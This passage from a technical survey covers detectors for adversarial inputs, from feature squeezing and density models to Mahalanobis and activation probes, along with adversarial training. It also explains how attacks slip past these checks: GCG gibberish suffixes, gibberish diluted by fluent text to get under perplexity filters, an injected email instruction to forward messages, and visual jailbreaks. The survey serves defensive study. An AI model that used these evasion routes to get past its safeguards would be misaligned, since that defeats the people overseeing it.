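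Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a picture the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and its squeezed copy (0.20, 0.75, 0.05). The distance between them is 0.70 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.4. With a threshold of 1.14, which Xu and colleagues used for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the detector refuses the picture. If the copy had received (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the distance would be 0.4 and the detector would accept the picture.

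Xu and colleagues combined three ways of squeezing:

- Reducing colour depth rounds each value to one of a few levels. With only black and white left, an attacker who moves a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 gains nothing, because both round to 0.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks.
- Non-local smoothing averages patches that look alike, even if they are some distance apart.

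Reducing colour depth and median smoothing work against different attacks. One version of the Carlini–Wagner attack changes few pixels but changes them a lot. On CIFAR-10, reducing colour depth to 5 bits detected less than 10% of these attacks, while median smoothing detected at least 98%.

The defender needs only legitimate pictures to set the threshold. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that at most 5% of the legitimate pictures in their training half exceeded, then measured performance on the other half. ImageNet, the third collection in their tests, holds larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

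| Pictures | Successful attacks detected | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks were versions of Carlini–Wagner, and on CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98% of each. It caught only 21% of the successful attacks by FGSM, the simplest method. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing undoes small changes well but that FGSM's changes were too large. With a stricter false positive rate of 1.3% on CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 62% of successful attacks.

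All eleven attacks were static, meaning they were not designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attack by He and colleagues fooled both the classifier and the detector on 68% of the digits tested, though it often changed the images conspicuously.

### The principal-component test

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so some patterns, such as a fine checkerboard, rarely occur. Principal component analysis (PCA) breaks pictures into patterns, called components, and ranks them by how much the training pictures vary along each. An attacker's changes can fall on any component, regardless of rank. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial pictures put unusual weight on the lowest-ranked components.

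Their test measures how much of each component a picture contains and divides each amount by its standard deviation in the training data. It then computes the variance of the rescaled amounts for only the lowest-ranked components (from the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10) and treats a high variance as a sign of attack. Rescaling exposes changes too small to see. If ordinary pictures have a standard deviation of 0.001 along some component, a change of 0.01 along it becomes a change of 10.

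Against one-step attacks, the test had a perfect AUROC of 1 on digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Against attacks with many small steps, it scored 1 on digits and about 0.93 on the other two. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their test by requiring the attack to keep the variance close to that of ordinary pictures. They found no adversarial digits this way, and the attack failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

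Carlini and Wagner showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that the perfect scores on digits came from the blank border around each digit. The pixels near the edge are almost always zero, so any attack that changes them stands out. They found that the test does not work on CIFAR-10, and that an attacker who knows about it can evade it on digits too. There was a sign of the problem with the edge pixels in Hendrycks and Gimpel's own results, where every one-step adversarial digit had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean digits, as one would expect after dividing by a spread of almost zero.

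### Testing a batch of inputs

As in PQ learning, examining many inputs together can reveal attacks that look ordinary individually. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used a two-sample test to compare a batch of new inputs with a set of legitimate ones. This standard statistical test assesses whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

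The test relies on a similarity function, which is close to 1 for nearly identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. From this it calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

(average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If the average similarity is 0.50 between two legitimate inputs, 0.50 between two batch inputs, and 0.45 between one of each, the discrepancy is 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. It should be close to zero if the two sets come from the same distribution. Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times to find out how large the discrepancy gets by chance. They raised an alarm if a discrepancy as large as the observed one would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

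They tried this on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. On the digits, the test needed 50 FGSM examples to detect the attack in all 200 repetitions, and 100 examples for an attack that changes only a few pixels. For an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average, even 500 examples were not enough.

Such a test detects any difference between the two sets, whether or not an attacker caused it. When Grosse and colleagues mirrored ordinary digits, the MMD from the training data was 0.31, slightly more than for a weak FGSM attack (0.28). The test also can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial. To detect individual adversarial inputs, Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra label for them. The retrained classifier detected over 99% of FGSM digits and 84% of those from the few-pixel attack, but its accuracy on ordinary digits fell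 from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

Newer tests need much smaller batches. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-sample test to the classifier's internal features instead of raw pixels, comparing how widely the features spread and how they react to random noise. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 4 steps out of 255, the test flagged nearly every batch of ten PGD examples, while an MMD test on internal features flagged 29%. An adaptive attack reduced the new test's detection rate to 82%.

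Mixing attacks with legitimate inputs reduces detection more. When only 10 of the 50 pictures in a batch were adversarial, the test by Zhou and colleagues flagged the batch 35% of the time, compared with about 4% for entirely clean batches. On a busy service, where attacks may be one query in a thousand, a batch test would need far larger batches or some way of grouping queries by user.

### FeatureLens and its 51 statistics

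A defender can combine many statistics if a single one is easy to evade. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each picture with 51 numbers. Nine describe its mix of coarse and fine detail, since adversarial changes tend to add fine detail. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions. One measures the density of edges, one measures texture, and the last is an MMD score for the picture's distance from a set of normal pictures. A small classifier, with at most about 30,000 parameters, learns from labelled examples which combinations indicate an attack. FeatureLens does not need access to the network it protects.

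Yang and colleagues tested the detector on FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.9% on test sets that were half adversarial. When it was trained on one kind and tested on another, accuracy ranged from 86% to nearly 100%.

The lowest result, 86.2% accuracy, came from a detector trained on Carlini–Wagner examples and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUROC was 0.99, which means it gave nearly all attacks higher scores than clean pictures, but the threshold it had learned from one attack was wrong for the other. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have the same problem.

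FeatureLens also detected visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a model that reads both images and text comply with harmful requests. Its accuracy was 87% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, and 98% when there was no limit on the change.

None of these tests involved an adaptive attacker. The attacks targeted the image classifiers or the vision-language model, and none was designed to keep the 51 statistics normal. Yang and colleagues offer a proof that adversarial and clean pictures are linearly separable in their 51 dimensions, but it only constructs a flat boundary between one clean picture and its adversarial version, which is possible for any two distinct points. It doesn't show that a single boundary works for all pictures, or that an attacker can't make the two points coincide.

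### Density models and why they fail

A density model, which learns how probability is distributed over the space of inputs, seems to offer a more principled way to recognize unfamiliar inputs. A low density suggests that an input lies outside the training region, and Bishop proposed in 1994 that a classifier should refuse such inputs. The method doesn't require examples of attacks or guesses about what they look like.

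Modern generative models made it possible to try this on photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one such model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow turns a picture into random noise through reversible steps, so the picture's density can be calculated exactly. They then gave Glow photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training data.

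The model assigned the house numbers a higher density than the animals and vehicles. Researchers usually report density as the number of bits per colour value that an ideal compressor based on the model would need, so fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures needed 3.46 bits on average and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number is about 2^3,300 times higher. A detector that refuses low-density pictures would accept the house numbers, and the first pictures it refused would be of the kind it trained on.

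Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same effect in two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. A model trained on clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, and one trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher density than faces. But the effect can depend on which of the two datasets the model is trained on, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density.

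Their explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them. In a simple model, each of the 3,072 values in a training picture follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the logarithm of the density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant. The average of x² is 1 for the training data and 0.25 for data with the same mean but half the spread. The narrower data lie closer to the peak, so their log-density is higher by an average of 0.375 per value, or 1,152 for the whole picture. In line with this, fading pictures towards grey raised their density, and pictures of a single uniform colour scored highest, at 0.59 bits.

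### Three proposed repairs

The model almost never generates a uniform picture, which suggests a way to fix the method. In the bell-curve example, the density is highest at the centre, but the region near the centre is so small that almost no samples fall there. Nearly all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, from the centre. Statisticians call the region where samples typically fall the typical set.

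Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For a batch of inputs, their test raises an alarm when

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training data | > t

where p is the density and t is a threshold set on held-out legitimate data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, and about 1% of legitimate batches.

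This method works less well when the new pictures have the usual density. The same model flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 pictures had almost the same range of densities as the faces, so no threshold could separate them. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that this is a basic limitation of using the density alone. Their tests used only ordinary pictures from other collections, but an attacker would only have to give each picture the usual density to avoid detection.

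In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed another repair that compares two models. One is trained on the original data and the other on randomly corrupted copies, from which it learns mostly background properties such as smoothness. The score is the log-density under the first model minus the log-density under the second. Both models assign a smooth image a high density, so the subtraction largely cancels the effect of smoothness and the score depends more on the content.

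Serrà and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary compression program to correct for the complexity of the image. They subtracted the picture's compressed size from the number of bits the density model needs, and treated a high result as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Suppose the program needs 5 bits per value for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3 for a house number. The CIFAR-10 picture then scores 3.46 − 5 = −1.54 and the house number 2.39 − 3 = −0.61, so the house number now correctly has the higher score. The program serves much the same purpose as Ren and colleagues' second model, since it too needs fewer bits for simple pictures.

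### Perplexity filters for text

Density is easier to use for text, because a language model already computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0001 have a perplexity of about 3,200. A perplexity filter refuses a prompt whose perplexity is too high.

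Such filters work best against attacks that search for effective tokens without regard to meaning. The best-known, GCG (Zou et al., 2023), appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to swap them, one at a time, until the model complies. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish, with fragments of words, code and punctuation. Heavy misspelling and random characters also raise perplexity.

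A long, fluent request can hide a short string of gibberish. If 40 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10 precede 20 tokens with a perplexity of 3,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 67. A filter can avoid this dilution by checking short stretches of the prompt separately, but then a serial number, a snippet of code or a sentence in a rare language is more likely to trigger a false alarm.

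Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which has little to do with whether it is harmful. A request to play a villain in a story can be fluent, and so can a harmful question that another language model has politely reworded, or an instruction such as "forward this message to all contacts" hidden in an email that an AI assistant reads. A perplexity filter can't distinguish these from legitimate prompts, because people write legitimate prompts just like them. Lowering the threshold would only make the filter refuse more of both.

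## Detectors that examine the network's internal features

A neural network turns an input into activations, vectors of numbers that it recomputes layer by layer. The last layer uses only the final vector to choose the label, so an attacker who changes the label must also change that vector, even if the change to the pixels is invisible. This is the main reason to look for attacks in the activations.

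### How a small change grows

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the relative change at each layer l as

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l(x) stands for the activations that the original picture produces at that layer and f_l(x′) for those of the altered one. They found that adversarial changes grow progressively through the network. Growth of this kind compounds quickly: if each of ten layers increased the relative change by half, a change of 1% would end up at 58%.

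Liao and colleagues first trained a network to remove adversarial noise from photographs. Against attacks that changed each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, it reduced the average distance from the original pixels by more than 60%, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14% because the small amount of remaining noise grew large again in the later layers. They then trained the denoiser to restore the activations in those layers instead of the pixels, and that version won a competition for defences.

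*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) points out that the perturbation budget limits changes to the pixels but not to the features. Its images of activations show strong responses in irrelevant parts of the picture.

The growth is uneven, though. In the experiments in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019), attacks mainly changed the direction of the activation vector in the convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns. Its distance from the original vector stayed small until the final, fully connected layer, where it jumped. A detector's success can therefore depend on which layer it examines and how it measures distance.

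### Softmax confidence

The last layer gives each label a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

The detector in Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, refuses an input when the largest of these probabilities is below a threshold. Practical versions of Chow's rule use the same measure of confidence.

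A classifier's confidence can be badly wrong in absolute terms and still rank inputs usefully. A digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but it was usually even more confident on real digits, so the AUROC was 0.90. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.95 against photographs of scenes and 0.97 against noise. Subtler differences were harder to detect. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC for recognizing words from blogs was only 0.61.

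Hendrycks and Gimpel left attacks, which can raise this confidence directly, to their paper on principal components.

### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of (10, 4, 4) and (6, 0, 0) both give a confidence of 99.5%. The energy score keeps the level:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

The energies in this example are about −10 and −6. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) refuse inputs with high energy, so they would treat the second input as more suspicious. In a real case they give, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number had nearly the same confidence (1.0 and 0.99) but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

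They tested the energy score on six collections of out-of-distribution pictures, setting the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures. On average, softmax confidence missed 51% of the out-of-distribution pictures and energy missed 33%. (Papers in this area usually call the share missed the "false positive rate", because they count legitimate inputs as the positives.) The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 with softmax confidence to 0.919 with energy, and it fell on house numbers and textures.

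Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. But the usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so it does not directly reward low energy. They also offer a version that does, by retraining the classifier with a penalty when a training picture's energy is too high or when the energy of a picture from a large, unrelated web collection is too low. This reduced the share missed to 3.3%, though none of these tests involved attacks.

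### Kernel density

The logits summarize the last hidden layer in a few numbers, so the layer itself may give a detector more information. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that ordinary pictures with the same label form a cluster in this layer. An adversarial picture that the network labels "cat" has moved out of its original cluster but may still lie outside the cluster of real cats.

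Their detector records the last hidden layer's activations, φ(x), for every training picture. For a new picture with predicted label t, it computes

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

where the sum runs over the training pictures xᵢ with label t, and σ sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, a neighbour at distance 0.5 adds 0.78 and one at distance 2 adds 0.02. A low total is suspicious.

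This fails if the attack ends up close to the wrong label's cluster. Feinman and colleagues therefore also measured uncertainty, by running the network 50 times, randomly switching off half the units in certain layers each time, and checking how much the output varied. The two measures can give very different results. One version of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, keeps changing the picture well after the label has changed. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the resulting pictures had higher uncertainty than their originals, but 99% had lower density.

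Feinman and colleagues tested the combined detector on FGSM, two versions of BIM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels. The overall AUROC was 0.93 on handwritten digits, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on house numbers. The lowest result was 0.72, for FGSM on CIFAR-10. The legitimate inputs included copies with random noise as large as the attacks' changes, so the detector could not succeed just by flagging every altered image.

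### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have equally dense surroundings that differ in shape. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a plane it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies the number by 2ᵐ. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of a point describes how fast the number grows. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

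LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7. Neighbours at distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 give 12.5, because they are all about equally far away, as is typical in high-dimensional spaces.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, expected adversarial pictures to have high local intrinsic dimensionality. Ordinary pictures vary in relatively few ways, so they lie near a surface with few dimensions. An attacker can change every pixel independently and push a picture off this surface, to a place where its neighbours come from several surfaces.

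At every layer of the network, their detector estimates an input's LID from the 20 or 30 nearest inputs in a batch of 100 legitimate ones. A logistic regression, trained on ordinary, noisy and adversarial pictures, combines the estimates. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.82 for one-step attacks, 0.83 and 0.998 for two versions of BIM, 0.96 for JSMA and 0.99 for Carlini–Wagner. Kernel density alone scored 0.65 on the one-step attacks and 0.91 on Carlini–Wagner. The detector's success came mostly from the last few layers, in line with the late jump in distance.

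Attacks with other settings were harder to detect. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) trained the detector on attacks that put the wrong label ahead by varying margins, and found that it performed poorly at every margin. The detector also performed poorly on high-margin examples built on a different network. An attacker without access to the original network might well use such examples.

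### The Mahalanobis detector

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, although some features vary far more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For a point z and a cluster with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), its square is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by that feature's variance. Take a cluster with mean (0, 0) and variances 1 and 0.01. The point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/1 = 4. The point (0, 0.5) is nearer in ordinary distance, but its squared distance is 0.5²/0.01 = 25, because it lies five standard deviations from the mean in a direction where the data hardly vary.

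The matrix also accounts for correlations. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The squared distance is about 1 for the point (1, 1) but 20 for (1, −1), where one feature is up and the other is down. The principal-component test rescales pixels in much the same way, but the Mahalanobis detector works on features that the network has learned.

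Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built the detector in four steps.

1. At each layer, compute the mean activations of the training pictures for each label, and one covariance matrix that all labels share.
2. For a new picture, find the label whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance.
3. Alter the picture very slightly to bring it closer to that mean, then measure the distance again. In their experiments, this separated legitimate from unfamiliar pictures more clearly.
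4. Add up the distances from all layers, using weights learned by logistic regression from examples of both kinds.

Steps 3 and 4 greatly improve detection. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%, softmax confidence detected 32% of images of house numbers. The plain Mahalanobis distance at the final layer detected 55%. Adding step 3 raised this to 92%, and also using all layers (step 4) raised it to 96%.

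Lee and colleagues also compared three detectors on attacks against a CIFAR-10 network. The DeepFool attack looks for a very small change that crosses the boundary between labels. The table gives each detector's AUROC after training on the attack it faced.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density and softmax confidence | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
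| LID | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |

LID scored only 0.82 on Carlini–Wagner here, compared with 0.99 in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The two teams used different networks and may have used different attack settings. A detection score from one paper therefore does not reliably predict how the same method will perform elsewhere.

When the detectors were trained only on FGSM, the Mahalanobis detector still scored 0.99 on BIM and 0.94 on Carlini–Wagner, but fell to 0.78 on DeepFool. The density detector scored 0.16 on BIM, so it usually rated attacked pictures as less suspicious than ordinary ones. Ma and colleagues saw something similar with dropout uncertainty, and suggested that BIM can push a picture so far past the decision boundary that the network's uncertainty becomes unusually low. A detector that learned from FGSM to treat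 uncertainty as a sign of attack would then rate such a picture as less suspicious than an ordinary one.

### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis detector works best if each label's activations follow a multivariate bell curve. Lee and colleagues justified this by showing that bell curves with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. But other distributions can also lead to a softmax classifier, so having one does not imply that the activations follow bell curves. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the activations and found that no label's activations followed such a curve.

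Their own method makes no assumption about the shape. It scales the activations of the layer before the logits to length 1, giving a vector z, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest training picture as the score:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

For CIFAR-10, they used k = 50. Setting the threshold requires only legitimate data, and *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still does it in essentially the same way. It computes r_k for each of n reference inputs, sorts the results and picks a threshold that leaves a chosen share α above it. With 10,000 inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance.

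Sun and colleagues tested their method on five collections of out-of-distribution pictures at a false positive rate of 5%. It missed 29% of the pictures on average, compared with 38% for both the Mahalanobis distance and energy, and 58% for softmax confidence. When they trained the network to pull pictures with the same label closer together, the share missed fell to 11%. Like Liu and colleagues, they did not test attacks.

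### What the benchmarks show

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has since compared about 40 methods, including these scores, under common rules. It separates "near" out-of-distribution pictures, which are hard to tell from the training data, from easier "far" ones. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other everyday objects, while the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. The table shows the AUROC for four of the scores.

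| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

No method was best everywhere. The nearest-neighbour score led this group on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain softmax confidence on the near ImageNet pictures. The Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing there, and a version that combines several layers scored 0.497. Subtracting the distance to a single cluster fitted to all the training data, as Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, raised the score to 0.77. The best method that leaves the classifier unchanged reached only 0.78.

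The original tests were easier, which probably explains part of the difference in results. Lee and colleagues tuned their main detector on 1,000 pictures from the same out-of-distribution collection it was then tested on. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used separate pictures for tuning, and dropped two popular test collections because obvious flaws in the images made them trivial to detect.

The benchmark includes a test in which the detector should accept distorted or unusual pictures of familiar things, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. All the methods did much worse on this test. In practice, a detector sensitive enough to catch unfamiliar objects may also refuse many familiar ones in poor light or bad weather.

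A good result on these benchmarks is weak evidence of security against an attacker. The pictures come from fixed collections that were not designed to defeat a particular score, and the AUROC measures average performance over them. An attacker needs only inputs on which the score fails, and can search for them with an adaptive attack.

Networks discard much of the information in an input, so different inputs can produce the same activations. If an altered picture of a dog produced exactly the same activations as an ordinary picture of a cat, a detector that reads only those activations could not tell them apart, whatever formula it used. Reading more layers makes such a match harder to achieve, but an attacker only needs a score below the detector's threshold. The detection figures above all come from static attacks, which did not try to produce such a score.

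### Better estimates of normal data

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to four problems: recognizing AI-written text, finding watermarks in such text, catching false statements by language models, and detecting adversarial examples. In each case, a pretrained network turns legitimate samples into vectors, and the detector measures how far a new sample lies from the nearest cluster of these vectors. A simple classifier trained on these distances makes the decision.

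The main innovation is in estimating the mean and covariance, which a few bad samples can distort. Suppose 95 of 100 reference values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the other five are errors at 20. The errors raise the mean to 1 and the variance to about 20. A new value of 6 should have a squared distance of 36, but the distorted estimates reduce it to about 1.25, so the value looks normal.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoid this by estimating the mean and covariance from only the most tightly clustered subset of the reference samples, often about 75% of them. They look for the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, a measure of overall spread. A second version drops individual features of a sample instead of the whole sample. Both versions give each label its own covariance matrix but share information between labels, whereas Lee and colleagues used one matrix for all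 labels. Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that with 1,000 samples per label and a subset of 750, the estimates stay bounded even if 250 samples per label take arbitrary values.

On text written by GPT-5.4, the new method had an AUROC of 0.969, slightly below the 0.974 of DetectGPT, an established method that compares a passage's probability with that of slightly altered versions. On text from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new method was the best overall. Tests designed for a known watermarking rule were generally better at detecting watermarks. The robust estimates protect the detector against bad reference data, a different problem from an attacker who chooses inputs after the detector is in place.

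### Reading a language model's activations

A language model computes a vector of activations for every token at every layer, and a small classifier can read these vectors while the model works. The simplest kind, a linear probe, estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is an activation vector, and w and b are weights learned from labelled examples. To build one, developers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer (for the last token, say, or averaged over the prompt) and fit the weights by logistic regression. The language model itself stays unchanged. The probe adds very little computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway: for a vector of 4,096 numbers, a single reading takes about 4,096 multiplications. By contrast, a separate model that checks every prompt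 has to process the text again.

A probe measures how closely a prompt resembles the harmful examples it was trained on. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) instead looks for prompts that differ from legitimate ones. Its detector fits a mean and covariance to measurements from several layers on legitimate prompts, then flags any prompt with a large Mahalanobis distance. The legitimate prompts include plainly worded harmful requests as well as harmless ones, because the detector is meant to find jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) rather than harmful topics.

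Estimating the covariance is harder for language models because their activation vectors are long. For 4,096 features, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand prompts. *Revisiting JBShield* uses a standard correction called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a much simpler one so that the inverse stays stable. The distances clearly separated legitimate prompts from prompts made with a variant of GCG, the attack that appends strings of gibberish. The detector also worked well on other types of jailbreak.

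A simplified case with two features shows how the two kinds of detector can give different results. Suppose harmless prompts cluster around (0, 0) and plainly harmful ones around (4, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction within each cluster. A probe trained on these examples flags prompts whose first feature is above 2. An outlier detector fitted to equal numbers of both has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 5 and 1. If a jailbreak produces the point (0.5, 5), the probe accepts it because its first feature is in the harmless range, but the outlier detector flags it because its squared distance from the mean, scaled by the variances, is about 25. A plainly worded harmful request at (4, 0) has a squared distance of only 0.8, so the outlier detector accepts it, and the probe or the model's own training has to stop it.

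## The case for training on adversarial examples

Supporters of adversarial training point out that a refusal leaves the task undone. If a detector correctly flags a stop sign with stickers on it, the car still has no signal to stop. If the model instead reads the altered sign correctly, no detector is needed and an attacker gains nothing by altering the sign.

Mądry and colleagues also objected that feature squeezing and other detectors lack a clear guarantee. Tests can show that a detector stops certain known attacks, but not that it stops every attack of some well-defined kind. Mądry and colleagues therefore started with the guarantee they wanted and derived a training method from it.

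### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The attacker solves the inner problem and the defender solves the outer one. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form from 1939. If the inner maximum is low enough for an input, no allowed change can make the model misclassify it.

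Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is NP-hard, so in practice the trainer runs an attack such as PGD and hopes it comes close.

1. Take a batch of labelled examples.
2. For each example, start from a random point within the budget and run k steps of PGD against the model as it currently is.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered examples, using the original, correct labels, and update the parameters.
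4. Throw the altered examples away and go on to the next batch.

Step 3 treats the attack as fixed, even though PGD would have found a different attack on a different model. Danskin's theorem from optimization justifies this. If one attack is the worst for the current parameters, it normally remains the worst after a very small update, so the slope of the worst-case loss is the slope of the loss under that attack.

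Suppose only two attacks on a picture are possible, and t measures how far an update moves the parameters in some direction. The loss is 2 − 3t under attack A and 1 + t under attack B. At t = 0 attack A is worse, and gradient descent on its loss raises t. At t = 0.1 the losses are 1.7 and 1.1, so the worst-case loss has fallen from 2 to 1.7. Beyond t = 0.25 attack B is worse, which is why the trainer has to attack the model again at every step. If the search had found only B at t = 0, the trainer would have lowered t instead. At t = −0.1 the loss under A is 2.3, so training on the weaker attack would have made the model less robust.

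The theorem doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that it still describes training well, since the loss on attacked examples fell steadily in their experiments.

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step. An attack with k steps therefore multiplies the computation needed for training by about k + 1. The true figure is somewhat lower because the attack needs no gradients for the parameters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for training with ten attack steps at nine times the ordinary amount.

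### What PGD training achieved

Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways, then attacked each version directly, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255.

| Trained on | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

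The network trained on FGSM examples did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network had learned to recognize them, but it had no resistance to other changes. Training on PGD examples gave real but incomplete protection.

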